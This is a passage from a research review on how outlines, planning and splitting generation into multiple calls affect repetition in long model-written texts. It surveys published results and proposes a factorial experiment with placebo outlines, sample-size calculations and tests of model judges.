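| Long plan | 54.0% |
| No plan, after fine-tuning on stories written from long plans | 45.7% |

The rater was biased against the unplanned stories because Lewenberg and colleagues kept only the 42 of 117 questions that best separated human-written stories from poor stories by a model without planning. People also preferred the planned stories, in 68.5% of comparisons against 22.9% for the unplanned ones, but there were only 35 comparisons. All these scores measure quality, not repetition. A typical question is whether the climax ties back to the story's themes, which a story could do while explaining the same event three times.

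A model can also plan and write in a single turn, as in *Integrating Planning into Single-Turn Long-Form Text Generation* (2024). In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B twice with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. They prompted the model to think and plan before writing in one run, and to write immediately in the other.

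They then compared each version's texts with those of six other models on 100 writing requests, using a larger Qwen model as the judge. The version that planned reached an Elo rating of about 1,200, and the other about 700. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, and a 500-point lead implies an expected win rate of about 95%.

This is a large gain in overall quality, and call length can't explain it. The gain's relevance to repetition is less certain, because the reward penalised paragraphs with overlapping meaning in both versions. Wu and colleagues added the penalty because a model rewarded for length can reach its target by writing nearly identical paragraphs. If the penalty worked, there was little repetition left for planning to remove.

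Wu and colleagues suggest that thinking first helps the model divide up the content and spread it across the text, much as the lighthouse outline does. But their prompt also asked the model to consider tone and audience and to review its work, so the rating combines the effects of all these instructions.

### When the outline repeats itself

A model that repeats topics in its text can also repeat them in its outline. *GraphPlan* (2021) gives an extreme example from a story called "Married too fast". A standard sequence-to-sequence model, which turns one string of words into another, planned the events "be, be, be, fall, marry". The paper's method, which plans with a graph of possible events, produced "feel, decide, begin, start, regret". Over 1,000 test cases, the standard model repeated single events and pairs of events more often than the paper's method did. Stories written from repetitive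 plans were also repetitive.

A current model is unlikely to plan "be" three times in a row, but it might still plan two sections on the same topic, such as "public reaction" and "how residents responded". If an outline for the lighthouse article has ten items but only seven different topics, a model that follows it covers seven, whereas isolated calls cover eight on average when all topics are equally likely.

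An outline can also give each section its own topic without preventing the most common kind of repetition, which occurs within a paragraph. Drissi, Watkins and Kalita (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation using an Outline*, generated encyclopedia articles with and without outlines and found that the main type of error was too much redundancy. They describe sentences that would be acceptable alone but are followed by a very similar sentence later in the same paragraph.

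### When the text departs from the outline

The calculation for the lighthouse article assumed that every call writes about its assigned topic. Suppose instead that each call does so half the time and otherwise picks a topic at random, as it would without an outline. The table gives the average number of distinct topics in ten segments. In the right-hand column, the model's favourite topic is also one of the ten in the outline:

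| | 20 equally likely topics | One topic with probability one half |
|---|---|---|
| No outline | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Outline followed half the time | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Outline always followed | 10 | 10 |

When all topics are equally likely, following the outline in half the calls gives only about a fifth of the benefit of following it in every call. A call that departs from the outline leaves its assigned topic uncovered and may also cover another segment's. The loss is smaller when one topic is much more likely than the rest, because following the outline even some of the time keeps many segments from covering that topic.

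Recent models also stray from their plans. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 public-domain books. They summarised each book at several levels of detail and trained the model to work in reverse, from a request to a plan of the book, then to chapter plans and finally to the text. The model writes the plans and chapters as one continuous output, so the plans stay in the context.

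The researchers rated how closely each chapter followed its own plan on a scale from 1 to 7 and converted the ratings to percentages. The average was 73.1% for the first chapter, 65.4% for the second and 50.8% for the last, with a low of 37.2% in between. A score of 73.1% corresponds to a rating of about 5.4 and doesn't mean that 73.1% of the planned events took place.

Part of the first drop comes from the system's design, because the model makes a special plan for chapter 1 directly from the book plan and plans the other chapters only after writing chapter 1. Zierstek and colleagues take the later decline as a sign that the plan loses influence as the context grows, and they consider the result too unreliable for whole books. This is a problem because cross-segment repetition has the most opportunity to appear in the last chapters. A pipeline that restates the current outline item in each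 new prompt might avoid some of the decline.

Information also disappears between levels of the plan. For original fiction, a short preview of the book matched the user's request at 93.7%, the book plan matched the preview at 54.2%, and the first chapter matched the book plan at 39.2%. The last figure is partly expected, since an opening chapter can't contain everything planned for a whole book. The drop to 54.2% is more worrying because it occurs before the model has written any of the story. Forcing the text to follow the plan more closely is not an easy fix, since DOC's text became more repetitive under stronger control.

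### Better outlines and better texts

Even an outline that a model follows may not improve the text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, compared direct generation with DOME, the dynamic outlining system of Wang and colleagues, using three recent models. They counted contradictions per 10,000 words in 20 stories for each model and length:

| Minimum length | Method | Qwen3.5-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano |
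|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | Direct | 0.17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| | DOME | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 6,000 words | Direct | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| | DOME | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 12,000 words | Direct | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| | DOME | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

DOME's stories had fewer contradictions in five of the nine comparisons and more in the other four. Li and colleagues suggest that planning and memory help models whose direct writing is unstable, but that a loosely controlled pipeline can interfere with a model that already plans and tracks the story itself.

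The numbers are too small to establish this. The largest increase, for Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, is from roughly one contradiction across all 20 stories without DOME to roughly six with it. Contradictions are also a different fault from repetition, although a pipeline that fails to track the story could cause both.

An unusual strength of the comparison is that "direct" generation also used multiple calls. Li and colleagues counted the calls for five longer stories. With Qwen3.5-Plus, direct generation averaged 27 calls per story and DOME about 32. The gap was larger for the other two models, but still much smaller than the gap between a pipeline and a single call. A similar experiment that measured repetition would be more informative about outlines than most existing experiments.

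Song scored outlines and finished texts separately, which shows whether the frameworks with the best outlines also produced the best texts. The rank correlations between an outline's faithfulness and the text's relevance and coherence were about 0.45 to 0.58. With only seven frameworks, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The simplest framework, which writes in one call, ranked last for its outlines, but its texts ranked first on one of the two overall scores and second on the other.

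These results are a weak guide to how outlines work in ordinary use because the text scores come from six writing samples, the same model wrote and judged the texts, and the frameworks extracted their outlines from existing texts instead of planning new ones. Song did include one measure close to repetition, the entropy of two-word runs. For whole books, Song's versions of DOME and another outlining framework, SuperWriter, wrote about 19,900 and 19,800 characters on average, with entropies of 12.75 and 12.30. This hints that the outlining method can affect how varied the wording is. However, SuperWriter's texts varied enormously in length, so the similar averages do not mean that the compared texts were similar in length.

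### Three things called planning

Adding an outline to a prompt can change the text in at least three ways, and researchers refer to all of them as planning.

An outline makes the prompt longer and supplies names and details that the model can use, even if it doesn't divide the content well. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, tested the effects of length and content separately in image generators that write a short plan before they draw. They scored how well each picture matched the request on a scale from 0 to 2. The generator's own plan raised the score by 0.40, filler of about the same length lowered it by 0.05, and a sentence of about 30 words from an unrelated language model raised it by 0.34. In this case, the extra length didn't help, and a brief statement of what to draw produced nearly all the gain. Xu and colleagues warn that the result may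 not carry over to writing, because an image generator receives its plan differently from a language model. A placebo outline, made of filler of the same length, could test this for text.

Second, an outline divides content among the segments, as in the lighthouse article. This is the meaning most directly linked to repetition, but it doesn't require planning the whole text in advance. A program could keep a list of topics already covered and have each new call cover a different one. The step-by-step version in *MEGATRON-CNTRL* also chose material as the story progressed, and its stories were less repetitive than those from the version that chose everything at the start.

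Third, an outline lets later parts of the text constrain earlier ones. Marta's story ends with her leaving the stranger a reply in the logbook, which works only if the first segment doesn't reveal who the stranger is. A model that writes forward without knowing the ending might identify the stranger at once, then do so again in the last segment as if for the first time. Lewenberg and colleagues' method has the model invent the twist and the climax before the events that lead up to them. A list of used topics can't replace this kind of planning, because the first segment has to leave room for something that hasn't been written yet.

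An outline gives the model useful details, a division into topics and a known ending, so an experiment that removes the outline removes all three. If repetition then rises, any of these losses could be the cause, and only the known ending depends on looking ahead.

### Whether the gain reveals a planning deficit

In many of these systems, the same model writes both the plan and the text. GPT-4o writes AgentWrite's outlines, Gemini makes the plans in *Plan Before You Write*, and the model in *LongWriter-Zero* plans and writes within one output. If their plans improve the text, these models can make useful plans when asked, so writing better with an outline than without one doesn't show that a model can't plan.

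Re3 differs slightly because Yang and colleagues used different versions of GPT-3 for the outline and the story, and a program rejected any outline that was not a well-formed list. The events in the outline still came from a version of GPT-3, not from a person.

A more careful version of the argument is that models don't plan unless a prompt or their training leads them to. A model asked for a story would then write the first sentence without a plan for the ending. The evidence fits this claim, but it also fits others. The model might form some sort of plan and lose track of it after 2,000 words, in which case the written outline helps as a reminder. Or the outline might help only because it puts specific instructions close to the text they concern.

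The fine-tuned version of Gemini was trained on 500 requests and the stories written from long plans, but not on the plans themselves. It then wrote stories without a written plan and still achieved about three quarters of the long plan's gain. It may have learned to plan without writing anything down, or just to imitate the features of planned stories that the automatic rater scores highly.

However, asking a model to plan does not always work. Early in training, the version of Qwen that planned had writing scores close to zero, lower than those of the version that wrote immediately. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the time the model needed to learn the required format and how to use the thinking stage. The planning version overtook the other later in training, and its plans kept getting longer. How well a model uses an outline therefore depends on its training as well as on the prompt.

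A stronger test of a planning deficit is to give the same writing model outlines from different sources. If it writes much better from a person's outline than from its own, its own planning is a weak point. Drissi and colleagues came close to this in 2018. They tested one model that wrote articles directly, one that wrote from sentences extracted from a real article, and one that wrote from an outline the system had generated. Readers rated the results out of 5:

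| Source of the outline | Coherence | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| No outline | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Extracted from a real article | 3.14 | 2.90 |
| Generated by the system | 2.54 | 2.26 |

The generated outlines led to the worst articles, so that system did plan poorly. It also used outlines poorly, since even those from real articles didn't improve the ratings. Yet those outlines made the real articles much easier for the model to predict, lowering its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) from 31.0 to 20.5. The ratings cover only 70 articles, and the writing model had trained only on good outlines, which left it poorly prepared for bad ones.

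For newer models, the best comparable result comes from You and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's plans led to better talks after it had seen 20 examples of good plans. Without the examples, GPT-4 could still plan, but not as well as it was capable of planning.

Making a plan is also a different skill from carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues gave models the whole plan in their running-total task, and the models still became less accurate as the task went on. The book-writing system's scores also fell in later chapters, which suggests the same weakness. If a model repeats itself because it stops following a good outline, a better outline will help little, but a reminder of the current item or a record of what the text has already covered might help more.

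## How to test the two explanations separately

To find out whether outlines or short calls reduce repetition, an experiment must change each while keeping the other the same. This section proposes a factorial experiment, which tests settings in combination so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one and see whether it depends on the others.

*When More Data Is Not Enough* (2026) used this kind of design to study what a shopping assistant needs in its prompt. The experiment tested all 32 combinations of five kinds of context, each switched on or off. Every combination was run with the same five random seeds, and the request, model and product catalogue were held fixed.

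### What to vary

For long texts, the experiment would vary three settings:

- **Calls:** the model writes the story in one call or in several.
- **Visible history:** each call contains all of the earlier text, only the most recent part, or none.
- **Outline:** the prompt contains no outline, a real outline or a placebo outline, which has the length and form of an outline but does not plan the story.

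This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, but six are impossible. In a single call the model always sees everything it has written, so "recent only" and "none" need several calls. (A program could mask the earlier text, but masking can itself disrupt a model.) Eight of the other twelve resemble existing ways of writing:

| Calls and history | No outline | Real outline |
|---|---|---|
| One call, full history | Ordinary long call | *Plan Before You Write* |
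| Several calls, full history | Repeated requests to continue | AgentWrite, in sequence |
| Several calls, recent text only | ROLLING | DOC's rolling baseline |
| Several calls, no history | Isolated calls with only the premise | AgentWrite, in parallel |

The remaining four have a placebo outline.

Some of the twelve conditions can be equivalent. Several calls with full history are the same as one call if the program only continues the raw text. Comparing the two before the main experiment is a useful check on the program. With greedy decoding, they should produce the same story apart from rounding differences, and any larger mismatch suggests a mistake in the program. In the main experiment, each new call would open a new message and restate the instruction, as most pipelines do.

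Isolated calls without an outline need at least a section number in each prompt. Otherwise, the model receives the same prompt for all four segments and, with greedy decoding, writes the same text each time. If that text has 900 distinct n-grams out of 1,000, the cross-segment part of rep-n is (3,600 − 900)/4,000, or 67.5%. This repetition comes from the identical prompts and is unrelated to how pipelines work. Adding the section number makes this condition identical to one with a placebo outline of bare section numbers.

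An outline can also affect a segment through the earlier text. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, replayed the same record of an agent's actions to a model with and without the agent's plan. The agent had restated parts of the plan while it worked, so the version without the plan still contained some of it. In Marta's story, the third segment depends on its own outline item and on two earlier segments that the model wrote from the outline. To measure the item's direct effect, researchers could give every version the same first two segments and have the model write only the third.

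### What to hold fixed

Even a small edit to a prompt can have unintended effects on the output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that changing the patient's gender in medical questions changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, while only rewording a sentence changed it in 14.1%. Adding an outline is a much larger edit, so the rest of the procedure needs to stay as similar as possible.

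The same model should write all the segments and outlines. It should write one outline for each premise in advance, and every condition that needs an outline should use that one. If a stronger model wrote the outlines, its ideas would improve only the conditions with an outline, which would exaggerate the benefit of planning.

**Decoding settings.** Unequal temperatures, like those in Song's comparison, could create a difference in repetition or hide one. A repetition penalty can also have unequal effects if it counts only the words of the current call. In one long call, it would discourage the fourth segment from reusing the first segment's wording, but in a pipeline it would not, which would make the pipeline's cross-segment repetition look worse.

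**Total length.** Unequal lengths would bias the scores, usually against pipelines, because they produce more text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes the same bias in conversations, where the share of a reply's four-word runs that appeared in earlier replies naturally rises as the history grows. Asking the model for a set length is not enough, since the outputs that He and colleagues collected varied widely in length even with a minimum for every chapter. The program should stop each segment at the same number of tokens.

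Some long calls will still end early, and leaving those stories out could bias the result. In *When More Data Is Not Enough*, all ten failed runs had at least three of the five kinds of context, so the failures were not random. Researchers should report how many stories each condition completes and compare the segments that both stories in a pair contain.

**Segment boundaries.** The cuts must fall at the same token positions in every story, or the within-segment and cross-segment scores won't be comparable.

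It is better to leave instructions against repetition out of every prompt. The prompts in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) include the line "Do not repeat yourself or reuse content from previous chapters." If only the pipeline's prompt has such a line, its effect looks like an effect of the outline or the short calls. Putting it in every prompt doesn't make the conditions equal either, because a condition with four calls would include it four times, and a model without the earlier text can't tell what to avoid.

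Output filters would favour the pipeline because they work better on short segments. A final edit can remove repetition across segments, and Gu and colleagues note that later refinement can partly repair sections written in isolation. The scores should therefore come from first drafts.

A pipeline also usually puts the current outline item right before the new text. To match this in the single call, the program could insert each item as a heading at the boundary where its text begins.

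### Placebo outlines

*The Default Trap* (2026), a study of planning in agents that use software tools, points out that removing a whole plan also removes reminders and shortens the prompt. In that study, neutral guidance also changed the models' behaviour. Replacing an outline with other text, rather than deleting it, avoids part of this problem.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tests such a replacement with customer-service agents. Some agents received a plan for their task, and others received words from the shop's policy in random order, with the same word count and the same label. The real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points over the scrambled text, with a 90% interval of 1.2 to 13.4. The scrambled text did 1.9 points better than no plan, with an interval of −3.5 to 7.1. This suggests that the plans' content helped, but scrambled words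 differ from a plan in readability as well as content. A model writing a story might also imitate the scrambled words.

Four other placebos would each test a different explanation for the effect of an outline:

| Placebo | What it keeps | What follows if it works as well as the real outline |
|---|---|---|
| Outline for another premise | Length, form, readable events | The events need not fit this story |
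| Right items in shuffled order | Topics and details | The order of events doesn't matter |
| Bare section numbers | Headings | Marking the start of each section is enough |
| Neutral text of equal length | Length | A longer prompt is enough |

If a placebo has no effect, that rules out the explanation in its row. Each one has weaknesses, however.

An outline for another premise works as a placebo only if the model ignores it. Suppose the model is asked for a story about Marta but given an outline about two rival bakers. If it follows the outline, each segment has a new subject, and repetition may still fall because of planning. Researchers would have to check how many of the bakers' events appear in the text.

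The shuffled outline is only partly a placebo. It removes the sequence in which Marta finds the entry, investigates it and replies, but it still gives each segment its own topic. Shuffling is also useless if each call sees only its own outline item, because the calls would produce the same kinds of segments in a different order, and rep-n doesn't depend on segment order. For the test to work, each call must see either the earlier segments or the whole outline.

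Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested both reordered and empty guidance on household tasks in a text game. They changed the worked examples in the prompt, either reversing the steps of the reasoning or replacing it with a stock phrase that had no information about the task:

| Model | Original guidance | Reversed steps | Stock phrase |
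|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7% | 42.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 30.0% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% |

They conclude that empty guidance worked about as well as real guidance. That fairly describes the two GPT-3.5 models, but GPT-4 succeeded more often with the stock phrase than with real guidance, and Claude Opus succeeded much less often. These models are old, and the differences between them are a good reason to run the writing experiment on more than one model.

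The neutral text might be general facts about paper or printing. It should not contain writing advice, which could reduce repetition. Neutral text can also make the output worse, as filler did in all three image generators that Xu and colleagues tested. If it made stories more repetitive, a useless outline would look helpful by comparison. The condition without any outline guards against this mistake.

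### What each explanation predicts

| What reduces repetition | Shorter calls or less history, no outline | Real outline, same calls and history | Placebo outline, same calls and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short calls or a context reset | Less within segments | No further change | No change |
| Planning | No change | Less, mainly across segments | No change |
| Any text that resembles an outline | No change | Less | Less, by about the same amount |
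| A reset and planning, in different ways | Less within segments, more across them | Less across segments, especially without history | Little change |

If shorter calls reduce repetition, repetition within segments should keep falling as the calls get shorter and include less of the earlier text, with or without an outline. Researchers could test this by having the model write 4,000-word stories in two, four or eight calls and measuring repetition over the same 500-word stretches in every story. If repetition falls even when each call includes all the earlier text, that would point to the new message or the smaller length target as the cause. If it falls only when the program removes earlier text, that would point to the removal.

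Adding unrelated prose as a fourth kind of history would show whether an effect of the reset comes from the length of the earlier text or its content. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) used a similar control. Models wrote code about as well after a long, irrelevant conversation as in a single turn, but much worse when the task built on earlier turns, so the length of the history could not explain the drop.

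The mixed outcome in the last row is plausible because a reset ends loops but also removes from the model's context what the reader has already been told. An outline could then be useful mainly because it limits the harm from that lost context.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers test four of the conditions, all with several calls. The calls have either full history or none, and either neutral text or a real outline. The average rep-4 scores, which are made up, fit the mixed outcome:

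| History | Outline | Within segments | Across segments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Placebo | 12% | 6% | 18% |
| Full | Real | 11% | 4% | 15% |
| None | Placebo | 5% | 16% | 21% |
| None | Real | 4% | 6% | 10% |

The main effect of a setting is its average effect across the values of the other setting. For within-segment repetition, removing the history lowers the score by 7 points with both the placebo (from 12 to 5) and the real outline (from 11 to 4), so its main effect is −7. Replacing the placebo with the real outline lowers the score by 1 point with or without the history, so its main effect is −1.

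For cross-segment repetition, removing the history adds 10 points with the placebo but only 2 with the real outline, a main effect of +6. The outline lowers the score by 2 points with full history and by 10 without it, a main effect of −6. The interaction is −10 − (−2) = −8, meaning the outline prevents 8 more points of repetition without the history than with it.

| | Within segments | Across segments | Total |
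|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of removing the history | −7 | +6 | −1 |
| Main effect of the outline | −1 | −6 | −7 |
| Interaction | 0 | −8 | −8 |

Removing the history has two large effects that nearly cancel in the total score, so from the total alone it would seem hardly to matter. If we compared only the first and last conditions, we would see total repetition fall from 18% to 10%, and from the main effects on the total we would attribute seven of those eight points to the outline. But cross-segment repetition is 6% in both conditions. The whole fall is within segments, from 12% to 4%, and seven of those eight points come from removing the history. The outline mainly prevents the extra cross-segment repetition that removing the history would otherwise cause.

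### How many stories

Suppose readers call 30% of stories "highly repetitive" without a real outline, about the rate in the Re3 study, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 20%. They choose a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of stories needed in each arm, or group, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

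The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With only 100 stories per arm, as in each of Re3's main comparisons, the chance of detecting the fall is about 38%.

A factorial experiment uses stories efficiently because each one counts towards every main effect. With four conditions and 145 stories in each, both main effects would compare two groups of 290. Detecting an interaction takes far more stories. If the rate is 30% in three conditions and 20% in the fourth, the same formula with all four variances gives about 620 stories per condition.

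A test that uses rep-n can need fewer stories because rep-n is a number rather than a yes-or-no label. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, 63 stories per arm are enough to detect a five-point difference. But a few texts that collapse into loops can make the scores vary much more. With the 36-point standard deviation that He and colleagues reported without their remedy, the test would need about 810 stories per arm.

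Three people who read the same 100 stories are still judging only 100 of the model's outputs. If those stories happen to be unusually repetitive, adding annotators will not correct for it.

More readers do make each label more reliable. Under the simple model of careless answers used earlier for Re3, where κ (kappa) measures agreement, m readers make a story worth this fraction of a perfectly labelled one:

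m × κ / (1 + (m − 1) × κ)

With κ = 0.4, the fraction is 0.4 for one reader, 0.67 for three and 0.87 for ten, so the experiment would need about 725, 435 or 333 stories per arm, respectively. The number never falls below 290, however many people read each story. With κ = 0.04 and three readers, the experiment would need about 2,600 stories per arm.

Several stories from one premise are not fully independent either, since a premise that leaves the model little to write about may lead to repetition every time. Xu and colleagues averaged the results for each prompt before calculating errors, and Zhang and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead of single runs. The writing experiment could use one story per premise in each condition and compare conditions within premises, which can reduce the number of stories needed if some premises are more prone to repetition than others.

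### Checking the judges

Two arms of 290 stories, at 4,000 words per story, come to 2.3 million words, so researchers will probably want to use a model as the judge. The information given to the judge may matter more than the choice of model, as *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found with three judges on seven benchmarks. To detect repetition across segments, the judge needs the whole story. Its input should not include the outline or the story's experimental condition.

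The judge should also pass a test on stories with known repetition. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites earlier work in which model judges often failed to notice when long texts had been deliberately made less coherent. Researchers could paraphrase a paragraph from one segment of a human-written story and insert it into another segment. The judge would have to identify the two matching passages as well as give any overall score, because model judges weigh different aspects of quality inconsistently, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports.

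This test measures the share of planted repeats that the judge finds and the share of clean stories that it wrongly flags. If the judge finds 70% of the repeats and wrongly flags 10% of the clean stories, a true difference of 10 points between two conditions appears as (0.70 − 0.10) × 10, or 6 points. Detecting that difference would take nearly three times as many stories as with a perfect judge.

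The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors in every condition, which may not be true. A judge that detects copied sentences but misses rewritten ones would make a context reset look too effective, because a reset tends to replace copied wording with restated content. A judge can have this bias even if it agrees well with people overall. Xu and colleagues' judge agreed well with the majority of their annotators (kappa 0.73), yet on 40 prompts it gave a gap of 0.38 between two kinds of plan, compared with 0.03 for people. Researchers should therefore have people read a sample from every condition and check whether they find the same differences as the judge.
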